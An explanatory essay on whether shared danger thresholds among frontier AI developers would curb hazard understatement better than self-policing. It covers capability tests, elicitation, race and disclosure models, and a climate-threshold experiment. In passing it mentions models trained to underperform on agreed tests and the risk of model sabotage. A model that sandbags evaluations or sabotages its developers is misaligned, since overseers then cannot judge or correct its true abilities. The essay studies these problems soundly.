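# Shared danger thresholds among AI companies compared with each company policing itself

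## What danger thresholds are and who decides that one has been crossed

A danger threshold is a level of AI capability at which a model's developer has promised to add protections or stop. These promises come mainly from frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies that had published policies of this kind by December 2025 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). Nine of the twelve policies contained thresholds stated as capabilities. The thresholds most often cover help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. For the most part, each company polices itself by setting its own thresholds, testing its own models and judging the results. The alternative is for several companies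 to share a threshold.

The choice between shared thresholds and self-policing matters most in a situation like this one. A company tests a new model and finds signs that it could help a novice make a biological weapon. A rival is weeks from releasing a comparable model, and better safeguards would take longer than that to build. The company alone decides what the tests mean. Would it find the result harder to play down if the rival had agreed to the same threshold? Would the agreement change the company's actions or only its written statements?

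During 2025, several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, and released the models with additional safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The companies themselves decided to treat this uncertainty as a reason for caution.

### Capabilities as a stand-in for risk

A capability threshold is a stated ability of a model at which the developer must add safeguards or stop. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a typical one, which a model reaches if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. A risk threshold limits the expected harm itself, including both its likelihood and its severity. Aviation regulators, for example, set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure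 per flight hour. Safeguards are measures meant to prevent a model's abilities from causing harm, such as filters that block dangerous answers, checks on who may use the model, and security against theft of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A safety framework is the document in which a company publishes its thresholds, tests and promised safeguards.

Since risk is what people actually care about, it may seem odd that companies set their thresholds on something else. The difficulty is one of estimation. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected yearly harm from one kind of attack as

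E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm that a success does. For biological weapons they found the evidence too thin to support a number. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the developers' own industry association, gives much the same reason: AI has no long record of accidents from which to calculate, as aviation has. A capability test bears mostly on P, which a company can at least try to measure. The price is that a capability threshold leaves out circumstances. A model that anyone can download and modify is more dangerous than the same model behind a monitored service, though its abilities are identical.

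METR introduced the idea for the frameworks, Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. The frameworks are if-then commitments. As *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* (Pistillo, 2025) describes them, a company names in advance the capabilities that would make it too dangerous to continue without further protection, and commits to adding that protection, or to halting if the protection falls short. Part of their appeal was that people who disagreed about when dangerous models would arrive could still agree on what to do if one did. Legislators later built on the company documents, and *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, gives laws in California, New York and the European Union as examples.

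### From a model to a decision

Seven decisions come between training a model and adding a new safeguard: which threat to guard against, how to word the threshold, how to test for it, how hard to push the model in the test, how to interpret the result, whether to declare a crossing, and what to do about it. A crossing occurs when a model reaches the threshold, whether or not the company says so. When a company polices itself, it makes all seven decisions. Each leaves room for understatement, which is reporting a hazard as smaller than the evidence suggests, whether on purpose, through weak testing or by interpreting the results favourably.

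The choice of threat gets the least attention. If a developer sets no threshold for a threat, no model can cross it, and in METR's survey Meta's framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but not automated AI research. After choosing a threat, the company still has to decide what an attack consists of. Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into stages, from planning to delivery, and multiply the probabilities of getting through each. One very hard stage therefore makes the whole attack look unlikely, however much the model helps with the others. But some stages can be completed by more than one route. If the routes are independent, the probability of completing the stage is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…, so three routes with a 10 percent chance each give about 27 percent. An analyst who considers only one of them would estimate 10 percent and understate the danger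 before any testing begins.

Reasonable people can disagree about what "significantly help" means in a threshold, and about what the help should be compared with. OpenAI measures help to novices against the tools available in 2021. A company that compares its new model with last year's models may find only a small increase each time, even as the total increase grows. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that such comparisons can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal. A company can also change the wording of its threshold. Anterola and colleagues recount that in April 2026 Anthropic wrote that on a literal reading "many models already" gave significant help towards novel weapons, that this reading missed the risk it had in mind, and that it would probably revise the text. Anthropic's log of changes to the policy records the revision in May (Anthropic 2026).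 The new wording may well describe the danger better, but a company that rewrites a threshold its models have crossed as written is asking for a good deal of trust.

Two studies of models from about the same period show how much the design of a test can matter. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put 153 novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks and gave half of them AI models as well as the internet. The tasks together resembled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the novices with AI, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 percent of those without, which is not a significant difference. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices biology problems to solve on a screen, and those with AI were 4.16 times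 as accurate as those without. Whether mid-2025 models "significantly help" novices therefore depends partly on the test, and a developer that chooses its test after wording its threshold can to some extent choose the answer. Anthropic states in its current policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold. Tests go out of date quickly, which is a decent reason not to specify them, but this leaves the company with a lot of discretion.

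Testers also have to draw out the most a model can do, which is called elicitation. Too little of it makes any model look safe. Anterola and colleagues cite results from a simulated attack on a corporate network in which raising the amount of text a model could process from 10 million to 100 million tokens (fragments of words) improved performance by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off. A model's failure on a test therefore means little unless we know how many tokens it was allowed. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or make several attempts and keep the best, though it thought the effect was probably small. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outperformed the novices they were meant to help, so a trial with inexperienced users can also greatly underestimate what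 a model can do.

Test results usually need interpretation, and those of the laboratory trial could be read either way. Its main outcome showed no benefit from AI. Yet the novices with AI did better at growing cells (68.8 percent succeeded, against 55.3), a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants and reached it among those who attended nearly every session. They were also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. A pooled analysis put the benefit at about 1.4-fold, with a range from 0.74, which would mean that AI made novices do worse, to 2.62. Hong and colleagues had registered their main outcome before the trial began, so they could not switch to a more convenient one afterwards. A company running an internal test has no such constraint unless it imposes one on itself. A reassuring result can also go out of date as models improve. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans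 (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that the models had often given wrong advice, and that 2026 models were more accurate.

A few people at each company decide whether a threshold has been crossed. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of the policy, make the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives oversight to a Safety Advisory Group of the company's own leaders, who recommend safeguards. Much depends on whether they require evidence that a threshold has been crossed or evidence that it hasn't. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) recounts that in August 2026 the company decided, from internal tests and expert assessments, that it could not rule out that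 its unreleased model Astra had reached its highest cyber threshold. OpenAI treated that doubt as a reason to act and announced its decision the next day. Six months earlier, Anthropic had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, while conceding that ruling it out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. The two companies treated uncertainty differently, and nothing outside either company required them to treat it the same way.

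Outsiders can check such judgements only as far as the company lets them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposed a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities because no widely used one existed. Companies also design some of the tests themselves. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's account of an internal biology test built on 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. Keeping the results private is sensible because it prevents models from memorising them, but it also prevents anyone else from repeating the test. In MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers with only the public evidence tried to check Anthropic's finding that a model had not crossed the company's upper threshold for biological and chemical weapons.

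Last, the company must act. Nine of the twelve policies in METR's survey included conditions for halting deployment, and eight included conditions for halting development, which is more expensive. The wording is open to interpretation here too. Amazon promises not to deploy a model over its threshold without "appropriate safeguards", and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives its framework 25 percent for putting development on hold until controls are good enough. After its August announcement, OpenAI tightened security and paused the internal uses of Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements, but not the whole project. Some frameworks also contain a rival clause, which lets the company relax its safeguards if competitors lack comparable ones. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and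 says it cannot commit to doing the latter on its own. It argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

### Three meanings of a common benchmark

People who call for an industry-wide benchmark may want companies to share the same wording, the same test or the same consequence. An industry can have one of these without the others.

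Common wording is the easiest thing for companies to share. Anthropic and OpenAI already describe their lower biological thresholds in similar terms, as help to people with a basic technical background. But this has done little to settle whether a given model passes the threshold, and Anthropic itself has said that it is hard to be confident about that. The British government has recommended a stricter standard, quoted by Pistillo, that thresholds should rest on observations specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them.

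A common test would at least give companies the same measurement to argue about. Anterola and colleagues propose one for cyberattacks, in which every company's model attempts the same 32-step intrusion into a simulated network, with the same 100-million-token budget, the same supporting software and a number of trials fixed beforehand. Chance would still affect the results. Two successes in ten attempts, for example, are compatible with a true success rate from about 3 to 56 percent.

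A common test does not settle what a company must do about the result, as two cases from April 2026 show. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the simulated intrusion in two of ten attempts, and the company classed it as High under its framework and introduced safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten. Anthropic restricted access to the model, but its framework had no cyber threshold that required it to. A fully shared threshold is one that several companies define, measure and act on in the same way. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum and a common measurement, but they say enforcement would need an oversight body that does not yet exist. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements.

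### Error, weak testing and playing down

A company's announcement that its model has not crossed a danger threshold can be wrong because of honest error, weak testing or deliberate playing down. In an honest error, the testers ran a good test and interpreted it fairly, but were misled by chance, as anyone can be with a few dozen participants and a handful of successes. This is not understatement, because the evidence at the time did not suggest anything worse. Testing is weak when a better test was available but nobody ran it, perhaps because they were in a hurry or not eager for the answer. A company deliberately plays down a result when someone there knows what the evidence suggests and reports less danger than that.

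Honest error, weak testing and deliberate playing down look the same in a company's published report, but they need different remedies. Having other people repeat the tests catches honest error. A fixed common test helps most against weak testing if it states how hard testers must try to draw out a model's abilities, since a company can no longer pass by trying less hard. A common test does little against deliberate playing down if the company still runs it alone and reports what it likes. Catching that takes an external evaluator, a body outside the company that tests its models or checks its safety claims, with enough access to notice what is missing.

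### What would count as evidence

Shared thresholds are better than self-policing if they lead companies to report and act on crossings they would otherwise have missed or explained away. This is hard to observe directly because a crossing that a company has explained away does not appear in any record. The closest substitute would be to compare developers' verdicts with those of external evaluators who judged the same models on the same test. If developers regularly judged their models less dangerous than the evaluators did, and the gap narrowed after the companies adopted a common threshold, that would be strong evidence that shared thresholds help.

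A company's actions are better evidence than its announcements that a shared threshold changes its behavior, and the best evidence is an action that puts it at a disadvantage. Delaying a release because the threshold requires it, while a rival is close behind, is stronger evidence than declaring a crossing and installing safeguards that were already planned. Showing that members of an agreement behave better than non-members would not be enough, because careful companies are more likely to join. Comparing the same company before and after it joined would be more convincing if its models and the competition had not changed too much in between, but they usually will have.

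The evidence could also count against shared thresholds. Strict companies might relax to the common minimum. Developers might train their models to do badly on the agreed test while leaving the underlying ability intact, or the threshold might be so low that every new model crosses it and people ignore it. Direct comparisons of shared and private thresholds in AI are scarce, so much of the argument relies on models of competition, experiments and the record of other industries. These can show that a mechanism works in one setting, but whether it also works among frontier developers depends on how similar the incentives and outsiders' ability to check are in the two settings.

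## Why a competing firm understates a hazard, and when a shared threshold holds

A company that finds a hazard in its own model can lose by disclosing it, even when every company would be better off if all of them disclosed theirs. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the signatories, who came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, thought no company could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure". Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of that pressure. These models help identify what a company's choice depends on, and an agreement could change some of those factors, but the models should not be read as forecasts of what a real company will do.

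### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions take time, so a team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. With e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and with e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Capability matters more when μ is larger, because going from complete safety to no precautions adds only 1 to a team's score, which makes little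 difference if capabilities range up to 10 but a large one if they range only up to 0.5.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. (This is less strange than it sounds, since researchers may know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is.) If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning, rather than letting a rival win, is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, so the cut gains the team εse/μ. But the team would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and in that case it is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

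s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety if μ is at least en. The chance of disaster is 1 − s. Below complete safety, doubling the number of teams halves the safety each one chooses, and so does doubling the enmity between them.

Understating a hazard is one way to lower s, because the company then needs fewer safeguards and can release its AI model sooner. Every team in the model knows the exact odds of a disaster and none wants one, but each takes the risk because its rivals do.

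What the teams know about each other changes the result. If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), so the weak teams take the risks. If all capabilities are public, the leader's margin Δ over the runner-up decides. The runner-up can overtake only by dropping its own safety to just under s − Δ, where s is now the leader's safety. This is worth doing only if s − Δ is more than s(1 − e), the value of letting the leader win. The leader can therefore afford a safety level of Δ/e and no higher, which is very little when the race is close. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster for a few cases:

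| Teams | Enmity (e) | Weight of skill (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Less enmity between teams always reduces the danger. More teams usually increase it, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. Surprisingly, the race is always safest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. If a team knows it is level with a rival, it knows that a small cut in safety will win the race. A team that knows it is far ahead can be more careful, but only up to complete safety, so the safety gained in these races doesn't offset the danger of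 close ones.

This is a reason against publishing capability figures, whether they are test scores or measures such as pretraining loss (a model's average error in predicting text). *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that in a laboratory race, too, participants who had fallen behind tended more strongly to choose the unsafe option. Even if a company announces only that its model has crossed a threshold, rivals learn roughly how far it has got.

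Still, the result depends on each team choosing only once. As *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) points out, no team in the model can see a rival cutting corners and respond. The teams also learn only how capable their rivals are, not how careful they are. An agreement could try to separate these two kinds of information by having an external evaluator hold the scores and publish only whether each member had met its obligations. This would reveal less about who was ahead.

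Much greater openness might also work. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers companies that publish all their capability research at once. They then advance together, so nobody can get ahead and the reason to hurry disappears. A published score, by contrast, shows a rival that it is behind without helping it catch up. Gan concedes that real publication comes late, leaves out private work, and also reaches foreign competitors. A company whose business depends on being ahead is also unlikely to publish its research voluntarily.

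### Two companies with something to declare

A smaller example shows how repeated dealings change the incentive. Two companies each have a model that has crossed a capability threshold, and each must decide whether to declare it. A declaration brings new safeguards, delay and scrutiny. The table gives one company's payoff in each case:

| | Rival declares | Rival stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Company declares | 3 | 1 |
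| Company stays silent | 4 | 2 |

If the rival declares the hazard, a company gets 4 by staying silent and 3 by declaring it too. If the rival stays silent, the company gets 2 by staying silent and 1 by declaring. Silence is better either way, so both companies stay silent and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had declared. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Signing a common threshold doesn't help in a single round, because it doesn't change any of the payoffs.

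But companies release one model after another. Suppose each company declares its crossings until it notices the other hiding one, then stays silent for good. If a company hides a crossing in a given round, its rival notices with probability q. Both companies value a payoff in the next round at d times the same payoff now, where the discount factor d is between 0 and 1. Here, a company's payoff is T = 4 if it alone stays silent, R = 3 if both declare, and P = 2 if both stay silent.

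A company that hides one crossing gains T − R at once. With probability q it then gets P instead of R in every later round. Losing R − P in every round from the next one onward is worth d(R − P)/(1 − d) today. Honesty therefore pays if

T − R ≤ q × d(R − P)/(1 − d)

which rearranges to

d ≥ (T − R)/((T − R) + q(R − P)).

With these payoffs, honesty holds when d ≥ 1/(1 + q). This means d must be at least 0.50 if rivals always notice silence, 0.67 if they notice half the time, and 0.91 if they notice one time in ten. The condition is the same whether a company means to hide every crossing or just one.

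The discount factor, d, reflects both impatience for profit and the chance that the race ends before the next round. If a company puts that chance at one in three, its d can't exceed 0.67, however patient its shareholders are. Its rivals would then have to detect at least half of all secret crossings of the threshold to deter it from making one.

A shared threshold works mainly by raising q. Under self-policing, a company that hears nothing from its rival can't tell whether the rival's model falls short of the threshold, or whether the rival defines the threshold differently, hasn't tested yet, or is hiding the result. OpenAI and Anthropic have already treated uncertain results differently, so even honest reports that a model hasn't crossed the threshold are hard to compare. If both companies had to run the same test by the same date, a missing result would be obvious, and anyone with access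 to the released model could repeat the test. Common wording alone would raise q very little, since each company would still do its own testing.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes a probability similar to q, the chance that outsiders discover an unsafe team's disregard for precautions. If they do, nobody adopts the team's product and the team earns nothing. This punishment is immediate, so it doesn't depend on how much a company values future rounds. In the two-company example, if customers abandoned a company caught hiding a crossing, a 25 percent chance of getting caught would make honesty more profitable against an honest rival, even in a single round.

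The formula assumes that there are only two companies, with equal payoffs and no known last round. It also assumes that each company knows whether its own model has crossed the threshold, so it doesn't cover weak testing. In practice, a company could avoid having anything to declare by testing poorly, so an agreement must require testing as well as reporting. Finally, the formula assumes that each company is willing to punish a rival's concealment with concealment of its own. Both would harm the public, whose losses are not included in the table.

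Another assumption is that nobody accuses an honest company by mistake. Let f be the chance per round that a false accusation ends the cooperation of two honest companies. The condition becomes d ≥ 1/(1 + q − 2f). With q at 0.5, raising f from 0 to 0.1 raises the required d from 0.67 to 0.77. False accusations weaken the agreement because a company can be punished even when it is honest. A more sensitive test may therefore not help if it also leads to many more false accusations.

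### When silence counts as bad news

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued in separate 1981 papers that companies will disclose without any agreement. Their argument applies when a seller can prove what it knows and buyers know it has that information.

Suppose five companies each have one model, and the models' hazard scores are 1 (safest), 2, 3, 4 and 5. If every company stays silent, outsiders assume each model scores the average, 3. The companies with scores of 1 and 2 therefore gain by proving their results. Outsiders now assume that a silent company scores 4, the average of those remaining, so the company with a 3 proves its result too. The company with a 4 does the same, because outsiders would otherwise assume it scores 4.5. Only the company with a 5 is still silent, so outsiders can infer its score. This happens without rivals monitoring each other, because outsiders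 treat silence as a sign of a more hazardous model.

*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes an example of the same logic, in which an AI knows whether a defender is strong or weak and wants to help it. If the defender is strong, the AI proves this publicly and the attacker stays away. An attacker who sees no proof therefore concludes that the defender is weak and launches a major attack. The AI can leave the defender worse off on average than having no AI, and could avoid this only by committing in advance to say nothing. Companies with worrying results might likewise prefer an industry in which nobody publishes comparable figures, because their silence would then not reveal that their results are worrying.

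The argument doesn't work well for dangerous capabilities. It requires outsiders to know that the company has a result, but a company can say that testing is incomplete. It also requires the company to be able to prove good news, which here usually means proving that a model cannot do something. A model may fail a test only because elicitation was weak, so a company that tried hard and found nothing looks much like one that barely tried. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) makes the broader point that customers can't judge the safety of complex models, and that regulators and the companies themselves have very limited means of measuring expected harm.

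The audience also has to dislike bad news. Much of the harm from an AI system would fall on people who never bought it, so customers have limited reason to punish the seller. They may even welcome the news, since the same skill at finding software flaws that worries governments also attracts security teams, and a company might announce crossing the threshold as an achievement. A company may also have an innocent reason to stay silent. Detailed results from a biological weapons test could help someone build such a weapon, and Askell and colleagues accept that companies should withhold some information for safety and security.

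A shared threshold would fix part of this problem. A fixed test date removes the excuse that testing is incomplete, and a fixed level of effort makes companies' negative results comparable. An external evaluator could examine evidence too sensitive to publish and announce only the verdict, but none of these measures would make customers care about harm to other people.

### A dilemma or a stag hunt

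Askell and colleagues, then all at OpenAI, treat responsible development as a collective action problem and list five things that make cooperation more likely: trust that others will cooperate, a large gain when everyone does, a small loss for a company that cooperates alone, a small gain for one that takes advantage of others, and a large loss when nobody cooperates. In the two-company table, this means raising the 3 and the 1, lowering the 4 and the 2, and raising each company's confidence that the other will declare. Some of these conditions already exist in other industries. Askell and colleagues think drug companies most likely don't race to the bottom on safety because liability, regulation and customers have made safety failures expensive for them.

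Their remedies are to correct mistaken beliefs about rivals, do joint research, open development to oversight, and reward high standards. They admit that their model separates cooperating from not cooperating too sharply. When an agreement is vague, companies may not be able to tell who has broken it, and so have no clear breach to respond to. A shared threshold would define what counts as a breach.

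Askell and colleagues also distinguish the prisoner's dilemma from the stag hunt. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag if both stay at their posts, but either can leave and catch a hare alone. Staying is the best choice for each hunter only if the other stays too. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company breaks the agreement even when it is certain that its rival will keep it, so trust doesn't help without penalties. In a stag hunt, a company does best by being cautious if it trusts its rival to be cautious too, so it needs assurance about what the rival will do.

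Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt, as Askell and colleagues note. In the two-company example, suppose that d = 0.8 and that each company either declares its crossings honestly until its rival hides one, or always stays silent. If rivals notice every hidden crossing, two honest companies get a total of 15 each over all rounds, and two silent companies get 10 each. When a silent company faces an honest one, the silent company gets 12 and the honest one gets 9. Each company now does best by matching its rival's plan, so it should be honest if it thinks there is at least a 25 percent chance that its rival will be. An agreement needs more trust when detection is worse. If rivals notice only half of hidden crossings, the required chance rises to 50 percent, and if they notice a quarter, the company has to be certain that its rival will be honest.

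The heads of two frontier developers have publicly expressed stag hunt preferences. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* opens with an exchange from the World Economic Forum in January 2026, in which Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, faced the question of whether he would support a pause that all his competitors were certain to join. "I think so," he answered. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Such preferences are easy to express on a stage when no such pause is on offer.

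In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies advance a technology until they choose to stop, and the further the leader goes, the greater the risk of a disaster that ends both companies' profits. While the risk is low compared with the profits from advancing, each company prefers to continue whatever its rival does. Once the risk is high enough, each prefers to stop if and only if the other stops. Two AI companies could therefore start in something like a prisoner's dilemma and end up in a stag hunt as their models become more dangerous. This is a reason to set a shared threshold at a serious level of danger, where companies have the most to gain from stopping together.

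A company may still suspect that its rival will never stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when trust is low, both companies race until disaster strikes. At intermediate levels of trust, they may stop immediately or race to disaster, and either outcome is self-sustaining. When trust is high, two rational companies seldom race forever. The trust needed depends heavily on the payoffs. In one illustration, an endless race is so ruinous that a company should stop first even if it thinks there is only about a 17 percent chance that its rival is rational.

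Some researchers doubt that danger will restrain companies. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). In their model, firms in markets above a critical size race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Researchers also disagree about whether countries will race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that countries face a prisoner's dilemma, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

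### What an agreement would need

These models imply that a shared threshold changes behaviour only if companies can observe each other, breaches have consequences, enough companies take part, and the companies care enough about the future.

Whether a shared threshold holds can depend on how quickly companies can observe each other. A company sees its rival's released models, but the rival may use its most capable ones internally for months before release. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies this delay in a second model, in which two companies can speed up, slow down or pause while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the leading company's technology gets ahead of that research. If the hazard is low, no agreement to keep pace with safety research lasts. If it is very high, the companies keep to that pace however long the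 delay. In between, they do so only if the delay is short, because otherwise a company can speed up in secret and build a lead before its rival responds.

The permissible delay can be very sensitive to the hazard. With a constant hazard, and the profit and discount rates from one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, their formula gives a maximum delay of 0.61 units of time when the hazard is 0.9 per unit, but only 0.09 when the hazard is 0.6. Reducing the hazard by a third therefore shortens the permissible delay by about 85 percent. The units mean little in themselves, but an agreement that worked for very dangerous models could fail for moderately dangerous ones unless companies saw each other's internal models almost immediately. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator working inside the companies, such as METR, could shorten the delay.

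Faster news about whether a rival has stopped isn't always better, though. In *Racing to Ruin*, it encourages a company to stop first, since a rational rival will soon see this and follow. But it also reduces what a company loses by continuing until its rival has provably stopped, and if both companies wait for proof, neither stops. In one example, each company gives its rival only about an 8 percent chance of being rational. As transparency improves, an agreement to stop on a common date breaks down, and news must become much faster before either company will stop first. An agreement can reduce the temptation to wait by having an evaluator confirm both companies' compliance together, so that neither gains by waiting to see what the other does.

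The consequences of a breach have to affect whatever makes it attractive. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the threat is that both companies will race forever after any breach. This threat sustains restraint under certain limits on the hazard if each company earns more when both hold back than when both race. It is credible because a company's best reply to a rival that races is to race too, though carrying out the threat would be terrible.

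Gan calculates the effect of rules that cover safety but not speed. In the baseline, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. Each company keeps the benefit of arriving early but counts only a third of the hazard its speed adds. Requiring every company to use 25 percent of its computing power for safety instead of 5 percent lowers the chance of catastrophe to 54 percent. The reduction would be larger if the companies didn't respond by raising the share they use for capability research from 50 to 75 percent.

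Gan sees the same weakness in the White House accord of September 2026, because it provides for safety audits but not penalties or a limit on speed. A threshold that triggers a delay should therefore restrain companies more than one that triggers only safeguards.

Gan's figures are illustrative, and some look extreme, so their direction is more reliable than their size. The baseline comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under a common rule that maximises the companies' joint payoff, the same transition takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6 percent, but the companies nearly halt capability research, giving it only 0.06 percent of their computing power. The calculation also ignores the revenue from serving customers. If the rule may delay the companies by at most a year, the chance of catastrophe is 47 percent.

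The number of participants matters because a company outside the agreement can take business from those inside it. Suppose that in the two-company example an outsider reduces the payoff from declaring together from 3 to 2.5 and leaves the other payoffs unchanged. With q at 0.5, the required discount factor rises from 0.67 to 0.86. If the outsider takes a full point, declaring together is worth no more than staying silent together, and the companies will not stay honest however patient they are. Gan finds that one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all companies, because its rivals slow down only partly. A larger industry makes agreement more valuable but harder to reach. In Gan's baseline, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two racing companies, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that dividing the same resources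 among more firms shifts them from safety towards speed.

An agreement that relies on companies punishing one another later is likely to be weakest near the end of a race. A company that expects to win with its next model has few future rounds to lose, so its discount factor falls and the threat of a rival's later silence does little to deter it. The danger may peak at the same time. In Gan's baseline, three quarters of the total hazard falls in the last 3 of the 18 months. Penalties that take effect immediately, such as a blocked release or a large fine, would be more effective then because they don't require a next round.

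## Experiments on shared danger lines and on hired inspectors

The formal models assume that companies work out what they would lose by being cautious and act on the answer. Experiments can test whether people behave that way, but the useful ones so far have studied students, online volunteers and factories rather than AI companies.

### A catastrophe at 150 chips

Climate negotiators face a problem much like that of AI companies with a shared threshold. Every country is better off if all of them avoid a danger point, but each would like the others to pay for it. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, the economists Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) turned this problem into a game for 400 students in Germany, who played in groups of ten without knowing that it was related to the climate.

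Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips for the group and could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, including the buyer. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, a catastrophe cost every member €15. Before buying, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged to buy a number of chips. Everyone saw the proposals and pledges, but nobody had to keep to them.

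Ten groups played by these rules. For ten others, a spinning wheel set the loss between €10 and €20 after they had bought their chips. For another ten, the wheel set the threshold between 100 and 200 chips, and for the last ten it set both.

Of the 20 groups that knew the threshold, 18 avoided the catastrophe. In each of the two groups that failed, one student had bought far fewer chips than pledged. All 20 groups that didn't know the threshold suffered the catastrophe. Sixteen of them had bought so few chips that no spin of the wheel could have saved them, and the other four had at most a 20 percent chance of avoiding it.

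Uncertainty about the threshold also led the students to buy far fewer chips than they had pledged. With the threshold fixed at 150, groups proposed an average of 152 chips and bought 151. When it could be anywhere from 100 to 200, they proposed 166, pledged 158 and bought 77.

The difference comes from how much one more chip is worth to its buyer. Suppose the threshold is 150 and the group has 149 chips. The last chip costs €1 and saves the buyer €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, the same chip lowers the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer, plus the usual €0.05. The group gains €2 in total, but a selfish student won't pay €1 to get €0.20. The students therefore face a stag hunt when the threshold is exact and a prisoner's dilemma when it is very uncertain.

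Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation, probably because even the smallest possible loss, €10, was more than the €5.25 a student could save by not buying fifteen chips, which cost €6 and returned €0.75 to the buyer. Companies may therefore not need to agree on exactly how bad an AI catastrophe would be. But they would have to agree that they would lose more from a catastrophe than from caution, and some may not believe that.

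### How much uncertainty cooperation survives

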